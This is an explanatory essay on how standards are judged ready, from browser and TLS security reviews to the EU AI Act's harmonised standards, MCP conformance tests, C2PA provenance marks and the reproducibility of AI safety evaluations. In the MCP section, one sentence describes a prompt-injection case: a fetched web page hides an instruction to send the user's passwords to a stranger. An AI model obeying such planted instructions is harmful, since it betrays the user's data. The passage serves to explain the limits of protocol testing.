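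Mozilla rounded the figure, and Google limited its precision in Chrome as a precaution, but trackers were already interested in it. *Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) reports that in January 2016 researchers found two fingerprinting scripts reading the battery on 22 sites. In November they checked the home pages of the 50,000 most popular sites and found scripts reading the battery on 841 of them. Those responsible included 33 outside companies, of which 16 used the data to identify devices, eight used it for harmless purposes such as measuring performance, and nine had unclear purposes. Uber had meanwhile disclosed that people with a low battery were more willing to accept a higher fare. This raised the worry that a company might charge them more, but the paper cites no evidence that any did.

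Mozilla announced in October 2016 that it would withdraw the feature from web pages, and did so in Firefox 52 the following March. Safari's engine dropped it as well. The Russian browser Yandex reported a full battery to every site unless the user chose otherwise. Chrome kept the feature. Olejnik and colleagues found no earlier case in which browser makers had removed an entire API over privacy. They point out that the W3C could still have made the specification a Recommendation, because two interoperable implementations had existed in 2016.

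The measured misuse was modest. Scripts that identified devices appeared on 347 of the 50,000 sites. They usually combined battery data with many other details, and some were used to detect fraud. Nobody measured what users lost. Removing the feature was still reasonable, since few sites had put it to good use.

The specification covered privacy, and even suggested that browsers could report false values. But it gave no analysis to support the word "minimal", and the W3C's process at the time did not require any. Olejnik and colleagues think that a list of possible ways to fingerprint a device with the API might have exposed the problem. They admit that the excessive precision was hard to foresee from the text, because it came from how the browser passed on the operating system's figures. It was much easier to find in a working browser.

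### TLS 1.3 and analysis before publication

With TLS 1.3, the web encryption protocol that the IETF published in 2018, researchers looked for flaws while the text could still change. They had found many of the weaknesses in earlier versions only after those were in use, and the IETF had patched them one by one. This time the working group encouraged academic researchers to analyse its drafts, of which it produced 28, and in February 2016 engineers and researchers met at a workshop called *TLS 1.3: Ready or Not?*

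One important flaw was in a feature that the group was about to add to the tenth draft. The feature let a server ask for a user's identity partway through a connection, for instance when a visitor to a bank's website moves from the public pages to her account. Cas Cremers, who later worked on the WPA2 analysis, and three colleagues used the program Tamarin to model the draft with this feature, and found an attack on resumed connections, which reuse a secret from an earlier session.

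Suppose Alice connects to a site run by an attacker, who also connects to her bank. By relaying selected messages, the attacker can make the message record the same in both connections. When the bank asks for proof of identity, the attacker forwards the request to Alice. She signs the record of her own connection, the attacker gives her signature to the bank, and the bank mistakes the attacker for Alice. This was possible because the signature covered the record but no value that depended on the connection's secret key. The working group fixed the problem before any website relied on the feature by adding such a value to what the client signs.

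Another group, including Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute Inria, studied how an attacker could trick two modern programs into using an older, weaker version of TLS. The working group responded by adding a marker that a server puts in its reply whenever it agrees to an older version. A client that supports TLS 1.3 can detect the marker and end the connection.

Interoperability tests would probably have missed both attacks, but trials of the software revealed a problem that the proofs could not have shown. Some older network equipment dropped connections that used the new version, so the working group made the opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2.

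Analysis before publication missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019 and called Selfie. It affects two devices that share a key in advance and can each act as either client or server. An attacker sends one device's messages back to it, and the device accepts them as its partner's. The assumptions in the existing proofs excluded this situation, much as the WPA2 proofs had left out the combination of handshake and encryption. The working group also knowingly accepted a risk in an optional feature that saves time by sending data in the first message. An attacker can record that data and send it again, and the specification warns applications about this.

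This is only one comparison, and TLS 1.3 and WPA2 differed in more than early analysis. Anybody could read the TLS drafts for free, and many more academics were interested in them. Cremers and colleagues add that TLS 1.3's design is relatively easy to analyse, while WPA2 shares counters between mechanisms whose interactions are hard to predict. It is therefore uncertain how much the same effort would have achieved for Wi-Fi. But the flaw in delayed authentication clearly shows the benefit of early analysis, because the group only had to edit a draft to fix it, while repairing WPA2 required updates to phones and routers all over the world.

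### Do security and privacy reviews work?

The IETF requires every RFC to have a section on security considerations. In 2003 Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver wrote RFC 3552, a guide to writing these sections, because the existing ones had been "relatively weak". Authors must assume that an attacker can read, change, delete and insert any message on the network, but has not broken into the computers at either end. They have to state which attacks they considered, which they left out and why, and what risk remains for users. They must cover at least eavesdropping, replayed messages, inserted, deleted or modified messages, and attackers who sit between the two parties, and must also describe attacks that put a service out of action. Under these rules, the mail compression specification would have had to cover the tiny message that fills a server's disk.

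The guide gives authors good questions, but the answers depend on their knowledge and effort. WEP's designers knew about repeated keystreams and still chose a number whose possible values ran out in hours. The QUIC specification has a long section on security, yet it contained the gap that allowed Ang and colleagues to fill servers' memory. Such sections can therefore miss serious flaws. We can learn little from these cases about how many flaws authors have caught while writing a security section, because a flaw removed from a draft seldom becomes well known.

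Privacy review came later. According to Olejnik and colleagues, the major standards bodies had no formal process for it before 2013, when the IETF published its first recommendations. At the W3C it is now part of horizontal review, in which specialist groups review specifications from every working group. For privacy and security, authors begin by answering a questionnaire covering, for example, what information a feature exposes to a website and whether the website needs it. In 2017 the W3C's rules still did not require a privacy review, though groups often obtained one before Candidate Recommendation. These reviews varied in depth.

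The best direct evidence that such a review can work comes from the Ambient Light API, which lets a page read how bright the user's surroundings are. Reviewers examined the specification, tested the software and read its source code. They found that the readings were too precise, the same kind of mistake as in Battery Status, and both Chrome and Firefox dealt with it. The review had the help of Olejnik, who had recently found a similar flaw. Even so, in April 2017 he and Artur Janc showed that a page could use the sensor to discover which sites a person had visited. The page fills the screen with the colour of a link, which differs for visited links, and measures the change in light at the sensor.

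Warnings in a specification are also limited because the people who could act on them may never read them. The HTTP specification advises website authors not to put sensitive form data in a page's address, where others may see it. Olejnik and colleagues call this warning useful and necessary, but note that studies have regularly found sites that leak personal information in this way.

Olejnik and colleagues therefore recommend two further steps. Reviewers should examine early implementations as well as the text, and soon after a new feature is released, somebody should check how websites use it. Fingerprinting scripts are often among the first to use a new API, so an early check could find abuse before many legitimate sites depend on the feature. Academics have done most of this work so far, but Olejnik and colleagues expect them to lose interest as it becomes less novel. They suggest that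 browser makers or privacy groups take it over.

Only a check of this kind could have exposed the failure of P3P. Security and privacy reviewers look for harm that a specification might introduce, and P3P introduced very little. To discover that it was not protecting people, somebody had to compare what websites declared with what they did. Researchers started on this early. In 2003, one year after P3P became a Recommendation, a study found technical errors in about a third of the full policies it examined. The W3C had no procedure for reconsidering a Recommendation in response to such results, and it did not mark P3P as obsolete until 2018.

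## Which AI safety standards exist, and how are they judged ready?

Most documents called AI safety standards work more like P3P than like a Wi-Fi protocol. They set out what an organisation undertakes to do, and somebody else has to check whether it does it and whether anyone is safer as a result. ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and some other bodies, including IEEE, which wrote the Wi-Fi standards, write AI standards in the strict sense. An American agency, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission, and AI developers have written documents that are not standards but that companies use in much the same way.

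### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. A company that claims to conform must adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, audit its own work and have its managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must give reasons for leaving any out. The standard sets no limits for the systems themselves. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can earn a certificate if it has procedures for assessing and reducing the risk of rejecting good candidates, but it decides for itself how many such rejections to tolerate.

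ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, helps with assessing risk by applying ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. It contains only recommendations, so no auditor can certify that a company conforms to it.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. In June 2021, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The European Commission first requested standards to support the Act in 2023, before the law passed, and amended the request in 2025. The request covers the quality of training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, the developer's quality management and how to check conformity.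 JTC 21 is therefore writing both product standards and management-system standards.

The committee could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission found the international standard unsuitable because it and the Act differ in their concept of risk and in what the management system is for. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For the firm with the ranking software, a lawsuit is a risk under the standard's definition, and a good candidate losing a job is a risk under the Act's. The two overlap, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the firm to consider effects on people. Still, the case shows that a standard can be finished, published and open to certification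 but unsuitable for a particular purpose.

### Documents from outside the standards bodies

The US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts that it writes using ideas from anyone interested. NIST hands each draft to a standards body, whose members then develop it by consensus. The first topics included the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST published an outline on testing in July 2025. A zero draft could give the standards committee a better starting text and bring in people who can't attend its meetings. However, NIST does not have to try the text out before handing it over.

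The EU has a separate document for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Independent experts wrote a code of practice over several drafts, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and to assess at least four dangers:

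- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluate the model, add safeguards, report to the European Commission's AI Office and notify it of serious incidents. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. They assessed whether the code covered the legal obligations, as no company had yet worked under it.

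Several companies already had frameworks of the kind the code requires. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months. In most of them, the company sets a threshold at a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add protection against misuse or theft before going further. The company also chooses the tests, interprets the results and can revise the whole document. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, but they still set the thresholds themselves.

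Outsiders cannot delay a framework of this kind by objecting, as they can with a standard, so it lacks even the limited evidence of readiness that consensus provides. But the developers who write it know their own models and can change the text within weeks when a test turns out to be useless.

| Document | Kind | Who decides that it is ready | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system standard | National standards bodies, by ballot | Published in 2023; auditors certify companies |
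| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing risk | National standards bodies, by ballot | Published in 2023 |
| JTC 21's standards for the AI Act | Product and management-system standards | National standards bodies, then the Commission | In development; the Commission had approved none by February 2026 |
| NIST's framework and zero drafts | Voluntary guidance; preliminary texts for standards bodies | NIST | Framework published in 2023; zero drafts begun as a pilot in 2025 |
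| EU code of practice | Commitments by companies | The Commission and the AI Board | In use since August 2025 |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Company policies | Each company | In use; companies revise them at will |

### How a text becomes an ISO standard

ISO/IEC 42001 came from a joint committee of ISO and the IEC in which each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Countries that promise to take an active part are called participating members. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook that the two organisations share, a text like this goes through the following steps:

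1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the project, and at least five (four in a small committee) must promise to supply experts.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text. No ballot is necessary.
3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies comment, usually for two to four months. The committee's leaders look for consensus, and if they are in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting may be enough.
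4. **Draft International Standard.** All national bodies can vote for twelve weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final draft.** The members vote once more, for eight weeks, under the same thresholds. They can no longer change the substance, and the committee keeps any technical comments for the next edition. It can skip this ballot if the previous one passed and the text needs no technical changes.
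6. **Publication.**

A Draft International Standard can meet the first threshold and still fail the second. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. That is 70% in favour, which meets the first threshold. Four other countries also vote in favour, so 9 of the 34 votes are against. That is 26%, which is too high, and the draft fails. With six other countries in favour, exactly a quarter of the votes would be against and the draft would pass. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons aren't counted.

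The rule about reasons is useful because it makes a country name a fault that the committee can repair. But no step in the sequence requires anyone to use the text before publication. For ISO/IEC 42001, a trial might have involved asking ten companies to run the draft system for a year, then checking whether two auditors reached the same verdict on each company or whether the companies found more problems in their software. The Directives would have allowed this, and national bodies may have drawn on their members' experience when they commented. But the committee could publish without any such results, much as the IETF can publish a Proposed Standard that nobody has implemented.

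National bodies review a published International Standard at least every five years and vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. ISO asks about use during this review, and it normally expects at least five countries to have adopted or used a standard that it keeps. Even at this stage, it doesn't require evidence of benefit.

### Exceptions for immature subjects

ISO has two types of document for subjects that are not ready for an International Standard. A Technical Specification covers work still under development, or a subject on which agreement may come later. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A Publicly Available Specification answers an urgent need and requires only a simple majority. ISO publishes both for immediate use, partly to collect feedback, and reviews them after about three years.

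Several AI documents have been published as Technical Specifications. One of them, ISO/IEC TS 8200, sets out principles for keeping automated AI systems controllable, so that a person or another system can intervene. Like the IETF's Experimental label, the Technical Specification label indicates that the subject is unsettled, and experience can improve the next version. But users try out the document after it is approved, and no rule requires the committee to collect their results. If nobody reports back, the members can still vote to keep the document or to turn it into an International Standard.

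Committees that write laboratory test methods are a more substantial exception. They often have several laboratories test identical samples before publication so that the standard can state how closely the results agree. This practice is customary in certain fields, but the general rules don't require it of committees that write management standards.

### From European draft to legal force

A European standard goes through similar steps. In an annex to European Commission correspondence from February 2026, CEN and CENELEC describe a public enquiry, a formal vote of the national members and final ratification. In the enquiry, anyone interested can comment on the finished draft through a national body. In the formal vote, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A few populous countries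 can therefore stop a text that most members support. After ratification, each national body must adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

JTC 21's draft on quality management was the first of the AI Act standards to reach the public enquiry, on 30 October 2025. By then the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC had decided, as an exception, to let several of the drafts skip the formal vote and go straight to publication if members approved them in the enquiry. This saves months, but members lose the chance to vote on the text after comments have changed it.

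For a harmonised standard, the Commission must then decide whether to cite the text in the EU's Official Journal. European Commission officials plan to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under its criteria, a standard should:

- be consistent with EU law;
- be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices";
- contain reproducible and appropriate tests, so that companies can show objectively that they meet the legal requirements;
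- set requirements for the product's design and properties, and not for a company's competence or resources.

This review is more demanding than an ISO ballot, and it rightly asks for reproducible tests. But the officials judge reproducibility by reading the standard, so they can accept a test that two laboratories have never tried. The last criterion suits toys and lifts better than AI, because a quality management standard consists largely of requirements for the company.

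The review has already had some effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. A year later, seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, but they could not vote or take part in the drafting. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge describe the dilemma behind this arrangement, which is that the EU has strong reasons to leave detailed rules to private bodies, but the rules are too political for it to give up control. In practice its officials decide whether a text matches the law and mostly leave the experts who wrote it to judge whether it will work.

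### Presumption of conformity

Citation gives a standard its legal force at once, through what EU law calls the presumption of conformity.

If a standard has been cited, the firm with the ranking software can follow it and keep the records, and an authority that still thinks the software is unlawful has to show why. Otherwise, the firm must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend its answer. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, most developers of high-risk systems will carry out the assessment themselves, and the Act requires an outside check only in very limited cases. One is remote facial identification, where the developer needs an outside assessor unless suitable standards exist and it has followed them in full. An approved standard can therefore replace an independent assessment before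 anyone has measured what the standard achieves.

The presumption is defensible because it gives small firms a clear target, and the EU has used it for product safety since 1985. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But they can object only if someone notices that the standard is failing. That is harder with the software than with lifts, because faulty lifts cause accidents that are reported, while an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects usually never finds out why.

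Lifts also raise fewer questions of law. The journal article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never used harmonised standards to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. It argues that standards cannot do this, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must determine them. For the ranking software, a standard can prescribe how to compare the rejection rates of men and women, but whether a difference is unlawful discrimination may depend on what the job requires. The objection applies less to accuracy or record-keeping, where a standard can set out most of what needs checking.

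### The delays and the postponed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of the end of April 2025 set by the 2023 request. In February 2026 the European Commission said that it had cited no standard for the AI Act, was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission said it was not planning to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

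The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the Act. In its explanatory memorandum, it presented the proposal as part of a programme to lighten the burden of regulation. The start date would depend on when standards and other support became available, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Under the amended Act, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028.

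Even those dates may be tight. In 2024 a harmonised standard took 6.1 years on average from the Commission's request to its citation, according to a Commission evaluation cited by CEN and CENELEC. At that pace, a request made in May 2023 would lead to a citation in mid-2029. This is an average, not a forecast, and JTC 21 has had much more attention than most committees. But the usual pace does explain why lawmakers moved the law's date instead of the committee finishing sooner.

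AI is only part of a wider complaint about speed. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), lists delays in setting standards among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it aims to reduce the average from six years to four. The Commission would:

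- set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests;
- clarify when it can use common specifications;
- let organisations other than the three recognised European ones contribute;
- allow wider use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions;
- let companies use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity.

Better administration alone can't achieve the two-year reduction. CEN and CENELEC put the time between publication and citation at 1.2 years, with 0.3 for them to offer the standard and 0.9 for the Commission to cite it. They now offer standards as soon as they publish them, and the Commission had cut its share to 0.7 years by 2026. Even if citation immediately followed publication, the average would still be 4.9 years. At least another 0.9 years would have to come from drafting, comments and voting, the steps where somebody might find a fault.

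Using interim outputs would let companies rely on a standard legally before it is finished, but it would not shorten the work of finishing it. For example, a company might support its claim with a text that the committee has largely agreed on but not yet put to a final vote. Such a text would need even less evidence behind it than a finished standard does, unless there were rules on testing. With those rules, interim use could become the trial period that the present process lacks, if somebody collected the results.

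The proposal also addresses who takes part in standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a Chief Standardisation Officer, a Centre of Excellence, and new requirements for transparency and inclusiveness. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, welcomes the plan and expects open-source communities to benefit. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) stresses a greater role for smaller companies. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so the 2012 regulation remains in force.

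### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, criticized the process for writing the delayed standards in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission had a duty to make it open and balanced. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents to be public.

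The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission had first replied to the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it (European Commission, 2025). The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and asked, among other things, which criteria the Commission would apply to the standards and whether it had the expertise to do so.

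In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted a duty to monitor in detail but said the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the court's reasoning about public access did not apply to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also declined to apply the strict rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because those rules bar members with conflicts of interest and would exclude AI developers, whose knowledge the committee needs.

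The last argument is sound but limited. A committee without developers would probably write worse standards, but developers can disclose their employers and stay on the committee, as IETF participants routinely do on public mailing lists. The argument about legal effect is weaker, because by the time a standard is cited, the committee has already made the choices that outsiders might want to question.

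CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the cooperating bodies. They pointed to the public enquiry and to efforts beyond their usual practice, including a website for JTC 21 and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates, tells its readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and that they should ask their national standards body for details.

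The two sides also disagreed about who takes part. The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates. However, the answers were self-reported, and "independent" may include consultants, whose clients the complainant wanted identified. The Commission will be asked to approve the text these experts write, but it could not check their answers because it has no record of who employs them. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

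Some groups that represent affected people do have influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. Trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and a consumer association has experts in every working group. The EU gives the unions' confederation about €366,000 a year and the consumer association €1.37 million for their work on all standards, not just those on AI. Even so, the Commission acknowledged that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process and lack specialised skills.

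After the reply, Anjinho pursued the matter in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

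The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing measures with such a role in EU law should be transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the suggestions two days after the decision. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission, which maintains that it cannot dictate the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, so any change depends on their cooperation or on the new regulation.

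## Can these tests be carried over to AI safety standards?

Some of these tests carry over, depending on what the standard specifies. If an AI standard describes an interface, engineers can use the tests for Internet standards almost unchanged. If it describes a measurement, the nearest equivalent is to have several laboratories run the same written test and compare their figures, which government institutes have started to try. If it describes a management system, a long list of adopters shows little more than that firms can follow the text and auditors can check it.

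### Agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification for connecting AI applications to outside tools. To search a catalogue or add an item to a shopping basket, an assistant sends a request in MCP's format, and the tool's server answers in the same format. Different companies often write the assistant and the server, so an unclear sentence in the specification can stop the two from working together, as it can with mail servers.

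In May, the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that no change to the protocol's behaviour could become final until the shared test suite contained a matching test. Under the current rules, anyone proposing a change must first supply a prototype that reviewers can run. More than half of the Core Maintainers, who govern the specification, must then vote for the change within seven days. After that, somebody has to write the test and a file that lists every statement containing MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT. Beside each statement, the file names the check that covers it or explains why there is none. The test must pass on one reference implementation.

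The Model Context Protocol maintainers say a reference implementation is no longer enough because it proves only that one team could build the feature in one way. A Rust programmer learns little from a TypeScript version about whether her own code is correct. Tests sometimes came after a change was final and revealed that two supposedly compliant libraries disagreed. The file listing a proposal's MUSTs and exclusions makes gaps easy to see, since a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions is either hard to test or only half tested.

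These rules are stricter than the IETF's rules for a Proposed Standard, which usually needs no implementation, but looser than its rules for an Internet Standard. A change to MCP can become final with a single implementation, and evidence that separate products work together comes afterwards. The maintainers froze the text of the 28 July 2026 version, the first to which the testing rule applied, ten weeks before publication so that developers could try it on real workloads. The Agentic AI Foundation lists support for this version in the official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made libraries from which most products are built.

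Four libraries in four languages can't share code as the Web SQL browsers shared SQLite, but the same people can work on more than one of them. According to the programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a developers' conference, one Anthropic engineer leads the authorization work in both the TypeScript and Python libraries and also works on the conformance tests. If he misreads a sentence about authorization, both libraries and the test may repeat his mistake. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the two libraries are not fully independent readings of that part of the protocol.

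The project publishes each library's test results. A library must pass all the tests to reach the top tier and 80% to reach the second. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the official Ruby library passes 100% but is in the second tier because the tiers also depend on missing features and maintenance. Even a perfect score covers only the behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

Some of that behaviour matters for safety. In the July version, a server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's application, so no question should appear unprompted. An application must also check which login service sent a reply, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off one service as another. Conformance tests suit these rules well because they are clear rules about messages. Testers can send an unprompted question or a reply from the wrong service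 and watch what the application does.

The testing rule requires no security checks beyond the MUSTs in each proposal. It exempts advice on hardening a product against attack, and it allows authors to exclude requirements about what an application shows its user. If a server asks, "Delete 3 files?", a test can confirm that the question and the answer have the right format, but not that the user knew which files were meant. A web page that a tool fetches may contain a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The assistant can receive the page and obey the instruction without either side breaking a rule of the protocol.

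### Provenance marks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a specification for recording where images and other media come from. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that describes how the file was made and changed. The signature lets other programs detect whether anyone has altered the file or the record since.

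C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes separate requirements for products that create manifests, products that read them and the authorities that issue signing certificates. A company that makes an image editor must describe the editor and its security architecture, including how it generates and stores its signing keys, and sign a legal agreement. If the programme's staff approve, the editor goes on a public list and can obtain a certificate at one of two assurance levels, depending on how well its design protects the signing process.

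Much of this depends on documents that the applicant writes, whereas anyone can run MCP's tests. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk given before the launch, describes a plan to begin with applicants' own assertions and move towards independent attestation. Until that happens, a place on the list rests partly on the company's own claims, which staff check for completeness and plausibility. There are also two grades of trust in use, because C2PA closed its earlier interim list to new entries on 1 January 2026, but images signed under it still count as valid by the older rules.

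A listed product probably writes or reads manifests correctly. Its assurance level expresses confidence that the claims it signs reflect the product's intended behaviour, not that the picture is genuine. A conforming camera pointed at a fake photograph on a screen will sign an accurate record that it took a picture. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, stresses that C2PA isn't intended to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. It adds that the coalition's own analysis of harms recognises that people could lose control over personal information or have their speech suppressed. A photographer working under a repressive government might suffer both harms because her software conformed to the specification and recorded too much.

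The mark can help viewers only if they encounter it. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *C2PA content credentials* that a web crawl found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), and that 13 of those manifests were valid. The other images may never have had a manifest or may have lost it during distribution. As long as nearly all authentic pictures lack the mark, viewers can learn almost nothing from its absence.

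### Repeatability and reproducibility

Most tests of an AI model's safety are measurements, in which a laboratory gives the model a set of tasks and reports a score. They don't check whether two products fit together. Metrologists have long had ways to judge how far to trust a measurement. They consider reproducibility, which is how closely results agree between laboratories that follow the same written method, and repeatability, which is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same object under the same conditions.

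ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, relates the two:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r² is the variance of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L² is the variance between laboratories. Their sum, s_R², is the variance of single results from different laboratories. The table shows an invented case in which three laboratories each test the same unchanged model three times and score it out of 100.

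| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 |
| C | 77 | 79 | 81 | 79 |

The variance within each laboratory is 4. The variance of the three laboratory means is 22.3, which includes 4 ÷ 3, or 1.3, of noise left after averaging three runs. Subtracting that noise gives a between-laboratory variance of 21. The total variance is therefore 25, and s_R, its square root, is 5 points.

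If two results each have a standard deviation of 5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1. If the results follow a normal distribution, 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. One laboratory could report 72 and another 86 for the same model. Two runs in the same laboratory would rarely differ by more than about 5.5 points, so each laboratory would think its own figure fairly precise.

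Averaging a hundred runs in each laboratory would remove nearly all of the within-laboratory variance, but the 14 points would fall only to about 13. The remaining variation comes from differences in how the laboratories carry out the method, much as conflicting interoperability results come from a sentence that teams read in two ways. Reducing it requires finding those differences and revising the method to remove them.

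This matters most for a standard that sets a pass mark. Suppose the mark is 80 and a model would average 78 across all laboratories. With an s_R of 5, the model has about a 34% chance of passing at any one laboratory. A developer that tries three laboratories and publishes the best result has about a 72% chance, which makes the pass mark much less effective even if every test is run honestly.

### The joint testing exercises

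The government institutes that evaluate AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and ran their first joint test just before its opening meeting. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. They used public question sets they knew were probably too easy for it, because they wanted to learn about the testing rather than the model.

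The first set, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and two of them used the same examples. But the model answered 89.9% of the questions correctly in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number from the text. After correction, Singapore's figure was 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three results fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

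On SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension that includes questions with no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote their own instructions. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The US had spent more time improving its instructions and let the model reason step by step. The UK and the US gave margins of error of 0.4 points or less, far smaller than the gap of more than nine points between their scores. The variance of the three scores is about 22, close to the 21 in the invented example. This is not strictly an estimate of reproducibility, since the institutes were not following one method, but it shows how much results can vary when a written method doesn't fix the instructions.

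The correction on GSM8K has the same weakness as a repair engineers agree on at a hackathon. The three institutes now get similar figures because they looked at each other's work. A fourth laboratory might not match them unless the text it receives includes the details of answer length and extraction.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps by themselves. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this third exercise, which had two parts and nine participants, including the European Commission and institutes in Japan, Kenya and Canada.

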